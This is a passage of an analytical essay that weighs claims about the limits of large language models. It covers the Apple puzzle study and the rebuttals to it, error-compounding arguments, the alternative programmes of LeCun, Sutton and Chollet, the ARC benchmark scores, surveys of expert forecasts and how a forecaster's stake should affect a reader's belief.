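In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the study that Marcus called a knockout blow. They tested models built on these newer kinds of scaling. The industry had "staked hopes for AI superintelligence" on such models, according to Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025). The researchers used puzzles because they suspected that models had seen the answers to popular mathematics tests. People had done better on the 2025 version of one such test than on the 2024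 version, while models had done worse.

They used four puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers have to change places by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there.
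- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and the researchers analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and both kinds failed completely beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models produced shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the solution method didn't help. The researchers suggested that such models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

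Some of the Apple researchers had published a similar criticism of language models in 2024, so they too had a position to defend. The best-known reply was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Lawsen credited the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing and later said he had meant the comment as a joke, but it contained a serious objection. The Apple team had marked models as failing river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but such a boat can take at most five pairs across, so those puzzles have no solution.

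Lawsen also argued that models stopped because long answers were impractical. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so their success is weak evidence of reasoning. He conceded that most models had failed before nine disks, well within their output limits.

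Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping the larger River Crossing puzzles and all towers of more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that in the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40. Shortening the output to save space would not alone explain an illegal move. On the programs, they replied that a teacher who asks a student to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands.

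An independent replication supported parts of both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, which removes the problem of output length. The model still failed at about eight disks and above, but it solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. That solution takes nearly 200 crossings but is simple, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over a pair at a time. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of crossings work.

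Part of the collapse is simple arithmetic. If a model gets each move right with a fixed probability and never corrects a mistake, its chance of finishing the Tower of Hanoi is that probability multiplied by itself once for every move:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99% per move | Chance of success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
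| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0 | 2% |

A model that is 99% accurate would therefore seem to collapse at about eight disks, roughly where the Apple team saw a collapse. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, make the same point about the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the number of moves and small errors compound into a sharp collapse. But they also propose that genuine reasoning would decline gradually and that an abrupt fall points to pattern matching. Their own calculation counts against that inference, since even a small, constant error rate would produce an abrupt fall.

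Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same arithmetic to make the best technical defence of the models. With accuracy p per step, a model has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points lets the model complete a task ten times as long with the same odds. To test execution separately from planning, they gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked for a running total. GPT-5 could handle more than 2,100 steps at once and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. They concluded that such failures come from mistakes in execution, not an inability to reason.

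The error rate is not constant, however. Sinha and colleagues found that models without extended reasoning made more mistakes when their context contained their earlier mistakes, and that larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models did not. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for Checker Jumping and had them make each move separately. Errors clustered on a few hard moves. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2, using little reasoning, got these moves wrong more than half the time. A majority vote over repeated answers doesn't help when most of them are wrong. When the model also had to look eight moves ahead, it solved a 323-move puzzle in 80% of runs.

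Later models have solved harder puzzles before failing. Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles and found that GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did well on River Crossing, where the Apple team's models had failed with only three pairs. But none of the six solved the hardest water-jug puzzle, and nearly all failed at Sudoku. Any formatting mistake counted as a failure, so some of these results may understate what the models could do.

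The evidence therefore still supports the Apple team's narrower finding that the reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure, even when told how. There is much less support for the suggestion of a fundamental barrier, because the point of failure depends on the model, the puzzle and how the researcher asks for the answer.

### When discounting was right

People who dismissed reports of limits were often right about what would happen next. GPT-4's trouble with multiplication and the failures on the River Crossing puzzle had both largely disappeared within about two years. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in 2025 that the length of software tasks leading models could complete half the time was doubling every seven months. At that rate, a study of models' limits may be out of date before a journal publishes it.

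Researchers can still draw the wrong lesson from a good record of this kind. Suppose, hypothetically, that eight in ten reported limits disappear within two years. A researcher who dismisses all ten without reading them will be right about eight, but won't know which two will last. Models make things up less often than they used to, but this problem has lasted much longer than their trouble with arithmetic.

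Models still struggle with long tasks outside puzzles. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests models on everyday computer work, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model finished more than 10% of those that take over two and a quarter hours. Newer models have come out since, so it is useful to watch how quickly these percentages rise.

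Discounting evidence of limits also does harm even when the forecast behind it is correct. Choi made the limits of language models her main subject in 2024, found herself becoming "the negative naysayer", and told Quanta Magazine that she was now thinking about other problems. If careful researchers stop measuring limits because of the reaction to their work, developers will learn about the lasting limits later.

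### Insiders who announced limits

Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, told Wired in December 2019 that the field would hit a wall at some point, and that "in many ways we already have". His reason was that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold each year and had already reached seven figures. He thought nobody could afford nine or ten figures.

Pesenti's statement was against his interest, and it was wrong. OpenAI announced GPT-3 about six months later, and Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, a nine-figure sum. Pesenti had accepted that larger networks worked better but misjudged what companies would pay for them. The website Mind Matters nevertheless quoted his remark to support its view that minds cannot arise from undirected processes.

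Sutskever, who had helped build the 2012 ImageNet network and the GPT models, twice described limits to scaling. At a conference in December 2024, he said pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet" to supply the text. In November 2025, he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and said models generalise dramatically worse than people.

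These remarks carry some weight because they play down the approach that made him well known. He had already told Patel in 2023 that AGI would quite likely need something new, so they were less of a reversal than they seemed. By 2025 he was also leading Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory looking for a better way to make models generalise, so his forecast favoured his new research over his old.

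His forecasts are also loosely worded. Developers were still pretraining new models in 2026, and "as we know it" could fit almost any outcome. The claim about a hundredfold increase in scale is more specific, but nobody has tested it, because developers also change their training methods when they add computing power.

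## Rival programmes within deep learning, 2022–2026

Like Sutskever, the leading deep learning researchers Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and François Chollet called for new ideas, but they went further and rejected LLMs as the route to general intelligence. LeCun and Sutton have both won the Turing Award for work on machine learning, and none of the three wants to go back to hand-written rules. Each has his own alternative to LLMs and has founded or joined a company that is pursuing it.

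### LeCun's alternative

LeCun ran AI research at Facebook, later Meta, from 2013. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he asked how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals. He proposed a machine that learns a world model mostly by watching, then uses it to plan.

In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun explained why training an LLM-like network on video would not be enough. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the list is finite, but nobody knows a useful way to do this for every possible next frame of a video. If a camera pans across a room, a network might predict that a wall is coming, but it can't predict the texture of the carpet. LeCun said that he and his colleagues had spent about ten years trying to predict video directly, without success.

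His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns in three steps:

1. An encoder turns a picture or video with parts missing, x, into a list of numbers, s(x).
2. A second encoder, often a copy of the first, turns the complete version, y, into s(y).
3. A predictor estimates s(y) from s(x), and training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and s(y).

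The network never has to reproduce y itself, so the encoders can leave out the carpet. But they could also produce the same numbers for every input, which would make prediction perfect but useless, a failure LeCun calls collapse. One remedy is to train the network on mismatched pairs and push their numbers apart, but that takes a huge number of pairs. LeCun prefers to add a term to the training error that forces the numbers to carry information about the input.

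For planning, the predictor also receives an action and estimates the next state. The machine tries out a sequence of actions in its model, measures how far the predicted result is from its goal, and adjusts the actions to reduce the difference.

The best evidence for JEPA comes from tests of simple physics. In February 2025 Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues showed a JEPA network pairs of videos. One video in each pair contained something impossible, such as an object that vanished behind a screen. On one test, the network's prediction error was larger for the impossible video in 98% of pairs. Networks that predicted pixels, and LLMs that could process video, did little better than guessing. However, the LLMs had to answer in words, while the researchers measured the JEPA network's error directly. On a harder test that Meta published that June, most models of every kind scored close to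 chance.

The same month, Meta reported that V-JEPA 2, trained on over a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings, could control a robot arm in unfamiliar laboratories. Given a picture of the goal, it picked up and placed new objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. Google had already shown a system built on its Gemini LLM controlling robots that could follow spoken instructions and fold paper. The two companies used different robots and tasks, so their results can't be ranked.

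### Do errors compound?

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs is mathematical. LLMs are autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token at a time and use it to predict the next. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that these errors are independent. By the same arithmetic as for moves in the Tower of Hanoi, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

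P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.00004. According to PPC Land, LeCun presented the formula in slides from a New York University seminar and said that LLMs "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." He told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption". He also accepted that training could fix the answers to perhaps 80% of what people ask, but thought the remaining questions were too varied to cover.

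Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points to two further assumptions, that the error rate e is the same for every token and that a model can never recover from an error. If e is 1% and the model corrects 99% of its errors, only one token in 10,000 is an uncorrected error, and the chance of a correct 1,000-token answer rises to about 0.90. Correction only postpones the problem, because the chance falls below 0.00005 at 100,000 tokens.

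The result is different if no error is permanent. Suppose that a model goes off track with probability e at each step, and that once off track it recovers with probability r. Over a long run, departures and recoveries balance. If p is the share of steps on which the model is on track, then pe = (1 − p)r, so

p = r / (r + e)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.5, p is 98%, however long the task is. A model whose proofs go through a checker like Lean may work more like this, since it can retry a rejected step. Miranda proposes testing which formula fits real systems better but reports no results.

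METR's estimates of how long a software task AI models can complete provide an indirect test. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later found that its method had overstated recent values by up to 20%. If a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its chance of failing per minute fell from about 18% to about 0.3% between the two models. In May 2026 METR estimated 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, which is beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

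The philosopher Toby Ord found in 2025 that METR's earlier results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure per minute. LeCun's exponential curve therefore reasonably describes how a given model performs as tasks get longer. He was wrong to conclude that fixing the problem required abandoning autoregressive models, because those models themselves improved.

LeCun's own remedy is an energy-based model, which gives a whole answer a single number, low if the answer is good and high if it is bad. The system looks for a low-energy answer in an abstract space and only then turns it into words. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains that this avoids committing to one token at a time, but that converting energies into probabilities requires adding up a term for every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. LeCun avoids the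 sum by looking only for the lowest energy, but the system still has to find it, and an energy function that gives a wrong answer too low an energy will lead the search to that answer.

Errors can also accumulate in a JEPA planner, because each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. The standard engineering solution, which LeCun has described with approval, is to carry out only the first action, observe what happens and plan again. An LLM agent does something similar when it runs its program, reads the error message and tries again.

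### Two forecasts about LLMs

LeCun told Fridman in March 2024 that LLMs "certainly can't plan". He pointed out that they use the same amount of computation for every token, so they can't adjust the amount to the difficulty of the question. He expected systems that plan their answers to appear within a few years, but thought their design would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive LLMs.

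OpenAI released o1 six months later. The model uses more computation on hard questions by writing more tokens before it answers, and it is still autoregressive. LeCun was right that such systems would come soon, but so far he has been wrong about their design. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that a Claude model writing a rhyming couplet had activated the word "rabbit" before it began the line that ended with it. When they suppressed that activity, the model ended the line differently. Anthropic sells Claude, so the researchers have a stake in the result, but their intervention is better evidence of planning than fluent poetry would be.

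LeCun made his most specific forecast on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. He said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object will obviously move too. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT 5000" would never learn it from text.

Users later put the question to GPT-3.5, the text-trained model behind the first ChatGPT, and it answered that the object would move with the table. Its main training text ended in 2021, before the interview, so it probably did not copy the answer from there. The forecast failed within about a year. LeCun had underestimated how much a network can infer from sentences that mention tables, trays and moving vehicles without explaining the physics.

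More broadly, he claims that text contains too little information about the world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at 20 megabytes a second, has received roughly 10^15 bytes through the eyes. The text used to train an LLM in 2024 came to about 2 × 10^13 bytes, around fifty times less. But bytes are a poor measure of knowledge. Most of what the eye receives in one second repeats the second before, while text is already a summary, as Fridman objected. Children born blind also learn about the world, although LeCun says touch provides a similar amount of data.

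The claim now holds up mainly for physical skills. LeCun often says that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which no LLM or other AI system can yet do. In a debate reported by The Decoder, the physicist Adam Brown cited LLMs' success with Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. LeCun replied that LLMs have superhuman knowledge of text but lack a basic understanding of physical reality. In 2024 he also told Fridman that LLMs "can't really reason", a claim that has since become much harder to defend.

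### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) in Paris. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) puts its value at $3.5 billion before the investment. Observer reported that he told an audience in June that Meta's priorities had shifted towards catching up with competitors, and that he had realised he could raise enough money to continue elsewhere.

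LeCun now has a large financial stake in LLMs failing to reach general intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, noted that he was "also selling the alternative" when he warned that AI companies faced a "big bubble explosion". But he had published his argument against LLMs almost four years before he founded AMI. At the time he worked for a company that was investing heavily in LLMs, so his criticism did not suit his employer, though it did support his own group's research.

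LeCun's opinion had also changed before then. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus recalls that LeCun dismissed his complaints about GPT-2 in 2019 as a "rear-guard battle", then made similar complaints himself a few years later. Marcus wants credit for being first, so he is not a neutral witness.

According to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, LeCun concedes that LLMs are "becoming really good at generating code" but says this will not lead to human-level intelligence. AMI gave no date for its first world model when it announced its funding, so its investors are relying more on his judgement than on results.

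### Sutton and learning from experience

Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning. He has spent his career on the idea that an agent should learn from the consequences of its own actions, and in 2023 he joined Keen Technologies, which the programmer John Carmack founded to build AGI.

One of his main contributions is temporal-difference learning. An agent keeps an estimate V(s) of how well things will go from each situation s. After an action brings a reward r and a new situation s′, it makes the correction

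V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where α sets the size of the correction and γ says how much later rewards count. Suppose that a chess program thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, and after the next move thinks it has a 70% chance. With α at 0.1, γ at 1 and no reward yet, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52%. It doesn't have to wait for the end of the game, and nobody has to tell it the right move.

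Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that LLMs learn to say what a person would say, not to predict what will happen. He didn't regard predicting the next token as a real goal, because it isn't aimed at changing anything in the world. He argued that without a goal, no action is right or wrong, so a model in use has nothing to learn from. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake LLMs, in another case of the bitter lesson. When Patel suggested that an LLM could be a good starting point for such a system, Sutton said this was possible in principle, but that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it.

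Sutton had been more accommodating a few months earlier. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, predicted that data from agents' own experience would eventually dwarf the data people have produced. They wanted agents that learn continuously over years and are rewarded according to measurements such as a student's exam results or a user's heart rate, rather than people's opinions of an answer. One of their examples was AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more. AlphaProof also used a language model, a combination that Sutton distrusts. Silver has since left DeepMind to start a company that pursues learning from experience.

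AlphaZero is the clearest success for learning without human examples. In 2017 it learned chess and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules, and beat the strongest existing programs. But a board game has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games in a day.

Since 2024 reinforcement learning has also driven much of the progress in LLMs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model on problems with checkable answers, without showing it any worked solutions at that stage. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Sutton can fairly claim that his method worked, though critics can equally say that it did so because the model had first learned from human text. A model choosing 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have about a 1 in 10^94 chance of producing one particular answer, so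 it would practically never receive a reward. A model that already solves 15.6% of the problems receives a reward about once every six attempts.

It is also unclear how much these models learn from reinforcement learning. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that the original models, given hundreds of attempts at each problem, solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable, though other researchers have reported new abilities after longer training.

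Sutton's strictest demand is that a system keep learning while people use it. Developers still generally fix an LLM's weights before release, so by this standard LLMs have not refuted him. But no one has built a system that learns only from experience and can do what LLMs do.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet created Keras, a popular software library for deep learning, so he has helped to spread the technology whose limits he describes. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several details, his formula averages over many tasks the quantity

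(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

By this measure, a network that needs hundreds of hours of practice at a video game is less intelligent than a person who reaches the same score in two hours. The definition is sensible but hard to apply exactly, because nobody knows how to measure what evolution has built into people or how to compare it with an LLM's training text.

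Chollet's alternative to LLMs is program synthesis guided by deep learning. Given a few examples of inputs and outputs, the system searches for a short program that turns each input into its output. With 100 possible operations, there are ten billion five-step programs to try. If a neural network narrows each step to five likely operations, only 3,125 remain. In January 2025 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, announced Ndea, a company that works on this approach.

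### The ARC benchmarks

Chollet published a test, ARC-AGI-1, along with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, often combine several rules. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. It rewards efficiency as well as success, so a model that takes many more actions than a person to complete a level loses most of the points for it.

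| Benchmark | Early score by a leading model | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5%, GPT-4o, 2024 | 98%, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 3%, o3, April 2025 | 84.6%, Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Knoop set up to run the tests, published two scores for Astra on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. Both scores came from the same model, so the 37-point difference does not show progress over time. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison and said it was not claiming that Astra was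 AGI.

The standard harness is better for comparing models, but the higher score is also useful for judging what a complete system can do. Under Chollet's definition, any hints about the games in the special harness would count as built-in knowledge and lower the system's measured intelligence. General tools for remembering earlier moves would be much less of a problem.

### Do the scores count for or against Chollet?

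The breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 came in December 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called it a genuine advance. He guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning much as a program synthesiser searches through programs, which would make it related to his own approach. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, described o3's predecessor o1 as "just" an LLM trained with reinforcement learning, and said that o3 came from more of that training.

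That description counts against Chollet's guess about the mechanism. But he had also said, correctly, that larger pretrained models would not solve ARC by themselves. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model when it appeared in February 2025, scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1% on ARC-AGI-2 without extended reasoning.

Other high scores came from methods closer to his. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached 50% on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles by having GPT-4o write roughly 8,000 short programs for each puzzle and keeping those that fitted the examples. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung trained a network with only 7 million parameters, far too small to be an LLM, that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. It beat several LLMs of the time, but it was built for puzzles like these.

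Chollet's record on dated forecasts is good. He wrote in December 2024 that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, which he had not yet released, and the version of o3 that OpenAI sold the following April scored about 3%. That version differed from the preview, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. However, someone who designs a test after studying what models get wrong can more easily predict that they will fail it. As Bowman pointed out about NLP, such a test can make models look worse than they are.

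Benchmark scores can also overstate the ability of models trained on similar puzzles. OpenAI trained o3 on most of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, as the rules allowed. In December 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned colours. The puzzles were probably well represented in its training data, so high scores on the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks are weaker evidence that models can handle something new.

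How long a benchmark lasts may be more informative than any one score. LLMs did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 passed 80% in 11 months, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 passed 60% in less than six months and had risen further by November. In response to the earlier gains, Chollet told Patel in 2025 that he had shortened his estimate for AGI from about ten years to five. This went against his interest as a critic, though it may also have suited him as the founder of a company that hopes to build AGI.

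### What would prove them wrong?

The three critics disagree with one another almost as much as with the scaling proponents. In his 2022 interview, LeCun said that Chollet's test was "not really relevant" in the short term, and that reinforcement learning might become obsolete or easy once machines could learn world models. He reasoned that a reward occasionally gives a machine a single number, whereas a video gives it an enormous amount to predict. Sutton would answer that watching a video doesn't teach a machine what to do. They can't all be right about what LLMs are missing, although a future system might combine their ideas.

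Chollet has given the clearest test of his own position. He wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when no one can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This sets no deadline, but each time he builds a new benchmark, he could fail to find such tasks. He also told Patel in June 2024 that a model scoring 80% on ARC might well be on the way to AGI, though he would prefer that the model be trained only on basic knowledge of objects, numbers and space. The preview of o3 passed 80% within six months but didn't meet the stricter condition, because it had learned from a vast amount of text.

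LeCun and Sutton have been less explicit about what would prove them wrong. LeCun's examples imply that he would be wrong if a system built around an LLM learned to drive in 20 hours. But such a system would probably also learn from video, and he could then say that the video had supplied the world model. Sutton's argument would fail if systems that start from human text kept beating those that start from experience, even at learning on the job, but he hasn't said how long this would have to continue.

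Chollet's approach has the best claim to have beaten LLMs on a test that existed beforehand. In 2020 a contest entry that searched through combinations of hand-written operations, with no neural network, solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1's hidden puzzles, while GPT-3 solved none. Chollet's approach still led LLMs that answered directly in mid-2024, but o3 ended that lead in December, and the record scores since have come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, not from Ndea. JEPA's advantage in spotting videos of impossible events is more recent, but LeCun's colleagues chose the comparison, and no one had announced it as a contest. AlphaZero's victories came before LLMs could compete, so they don't show that learning from experience alone would beat an LLM at the work people now use LLMs for.

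## How much a forecaster's stake explains and how much it should count

LeCun, Sutton and Chollet have each founded or joined companies that would gain if LLMs stalled, while many of the people who disagree with them work for companies that would lose. If such stakes largely determine forecasts, survey answers should differ greatly by employer or speciality. Researchers have run several large surveys, but few of the published results compare these groups.

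### What the surveys found

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The wording covers every current approach, not only LLMs. Of the 475 participants, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. The 76% combines everyone's answers, so corporate researchers could have differed greatly from the rest. The total would be the same if both groups had doubted scaling at the same rate, or if 50% of corporate researchers and 82% of everyone else had.

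Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other AI with a physical body, while *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the report, gives 36% for its own topic. If the questions on AGI attracted a similar share, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people rather than the 475 reported in Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*. That would still keep the random error below about seven percentage points. The larger problem is that people tend to choose topics they already care about.

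This matters most for the questions on reasoning. About 62% of those who answered thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported this as the opinion of over 60% of researchers, but the figure came from the 55% who had chosen the topic, and 79% of them said reasoning was relevant to their own research. It is also unclear how to measure "half", as the dispute over Claude Code's harness showed.

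Subbarao Kambhampati and two other specialists in automated reasoning led the chapter. Only 37% of respondents thought a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning. The chapter suggests that researchers may need to communicate the success of formal methods better, but the respondents may have already known about formal methods and not thought reasoning required them.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly surveyed authors from leading AI conferences. In 2016, 352 of them estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Neither seniority nor number of citations predicted their answers, which fits the mixed results of tests of Planck's remark. Region mattered much more. The median estimate was 30 years among researchers from Asia and 74 among North Americans. In 2023, the group surveyed 2,778 researchers, who gave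 machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Doing every task and doing every occupation are nearly the same achievement, so most of the 69-year difference must come from the wording. Two groups of researchers could also differ just because they understand a question differently.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to forecast more accurately, runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments). In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. FRI's definition of AGI is demanding and requires AI to outperform a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

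Most superforecasters have no career in AI to protect, so a gap of only three years suggests that stakes don't shift the typical expert's forecast much in either direction. Opposite stakes could cancel out within the expert group, but FRI's first results from the panel, published in 2025, showed no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. The 2022 survey of NLP researchers also found at most a weak link between employer and opinions on scaling.

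### Why a gap would not reveal its cause

Suppose a survey did find a large gap, with employees of AI companies giving a 70% chance that AI will have some ability by 2030 and professors giving 40%. Bias, inside knowledge and self-selection (optimists choosing to join these companies) would each raise the employees' estimate, so we couldn't tell from the survey how much of the 30-point gap came from each.

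The right correction to the employees' forecast depends on how much of the gap between them and the professors comes from bias, self-selection or expertise. Subtracting 30 points for bias will improve the forecast if bias caused the whole gap, but will discard the best available information if the employees know more. Comparing people's forecasts before and after they change jobs can help identify self-selection. Identifying expertise requires scoring many forecasts after their dates have passed. One success isn't enough, because if the employees gave an event a 70% chance and the professors gave it 40%, its occurrence favours the employees by a ratio of only 1.75.

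### The allegiance effect in psychotherapy

In experiments, psychotherapy researchers have measured a related problem called the allegiance effect. Researchers with an "allegiance" to a treatment, meaning a belief that it is superior, tend to get more favourable results for it. Drug researchers can prevent such effects by not telling anyone which patients receive the drug, but therapists have to know which therapy they are giving.

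Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, examined 240 trials from 30 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of similar trials. They looked for signs of allegiance, such as an author who had developed the therapy or trained the therapists. For each meta-analysis they then calculated

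relative odds ratio = (odds ratio in trials with allegiance) / (odds ratio in the other trials)

The odds of a good result are the number of patients who have one divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio compares the odds with and without the therapy. The relative odds ratio, which compares the odds ratios found by allegiant and neutral researchers, averaged 1.31 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). If 40% of patients improve without a therapy and 57% improve with it in trials by neutral researchers, an allegiance effect of average size would raise the 57% to about 64%.

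The effect varied widely. Trials with allegiance had better results in 18 of the meta-analyses and worse in the other 12. The ratio was 2.39 where an author had both developed the therapy and supervised or trained the therapists, but this estimate is imprecise because it comes from only six meta-analyses. For cognitive behavioural therapy, the most common treatment in the sample, the ratio was 1.07, too close to 1 to show any effect.

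Outside checks may reduce the bias. The ratio was 0.99 (confidence interval 0.62 to 1.56) where researchers had checked whether therapists delivered the treatment as intended, and 1.54 (1.01 to 2.35) where they hadn't. But the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance.

Allegiance may not cause the better results. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* points out that researchers may prefer a therapy because earlier trials found that it worked better. Believers may also deliver it more skilfully, in which case correcting for allegiance would hide a real benefit. However, in 79 comparisons between treatments for depression and post-traumatic stress, Thomas Munder and colleagues found that allegiance was more strongly associated with the results when the methods were weaker. Bias would produce that pattern, although Dragioti and colleagues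 found no significant difference between better and worse trials.

AI researchers can favour a method in similar ways without intending to. They may spend longer adjusting their own system than a rival's, or choose tasks that suit it. The figure of 1.31 can't simply be applied to them. It also describes experiments, in which researchers have to count what happened to their patients. Forecasters have no results to count yet, so a stake may well influence forecasts more than it influences trials.

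### How far a forecast should change a reader's mind

A reader who can't check a forecaster's reasons can still ask how likely the forecaster would have been to say the same thing if it were false. Let W be the claim that there is a wall, meaning for example that no LLM will pass a particular test by 2030, and let R be a forecaster's announcement that there is one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

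odds of W after R = odds of W before R × P(R | W) / P(R | not W)

P(R | W) is the probability that the forecaster announces a wall if one exists, and P(R | not W) is the probability that the forecaster announces one if none exists. A reader who gives W a 30% chance starts with odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

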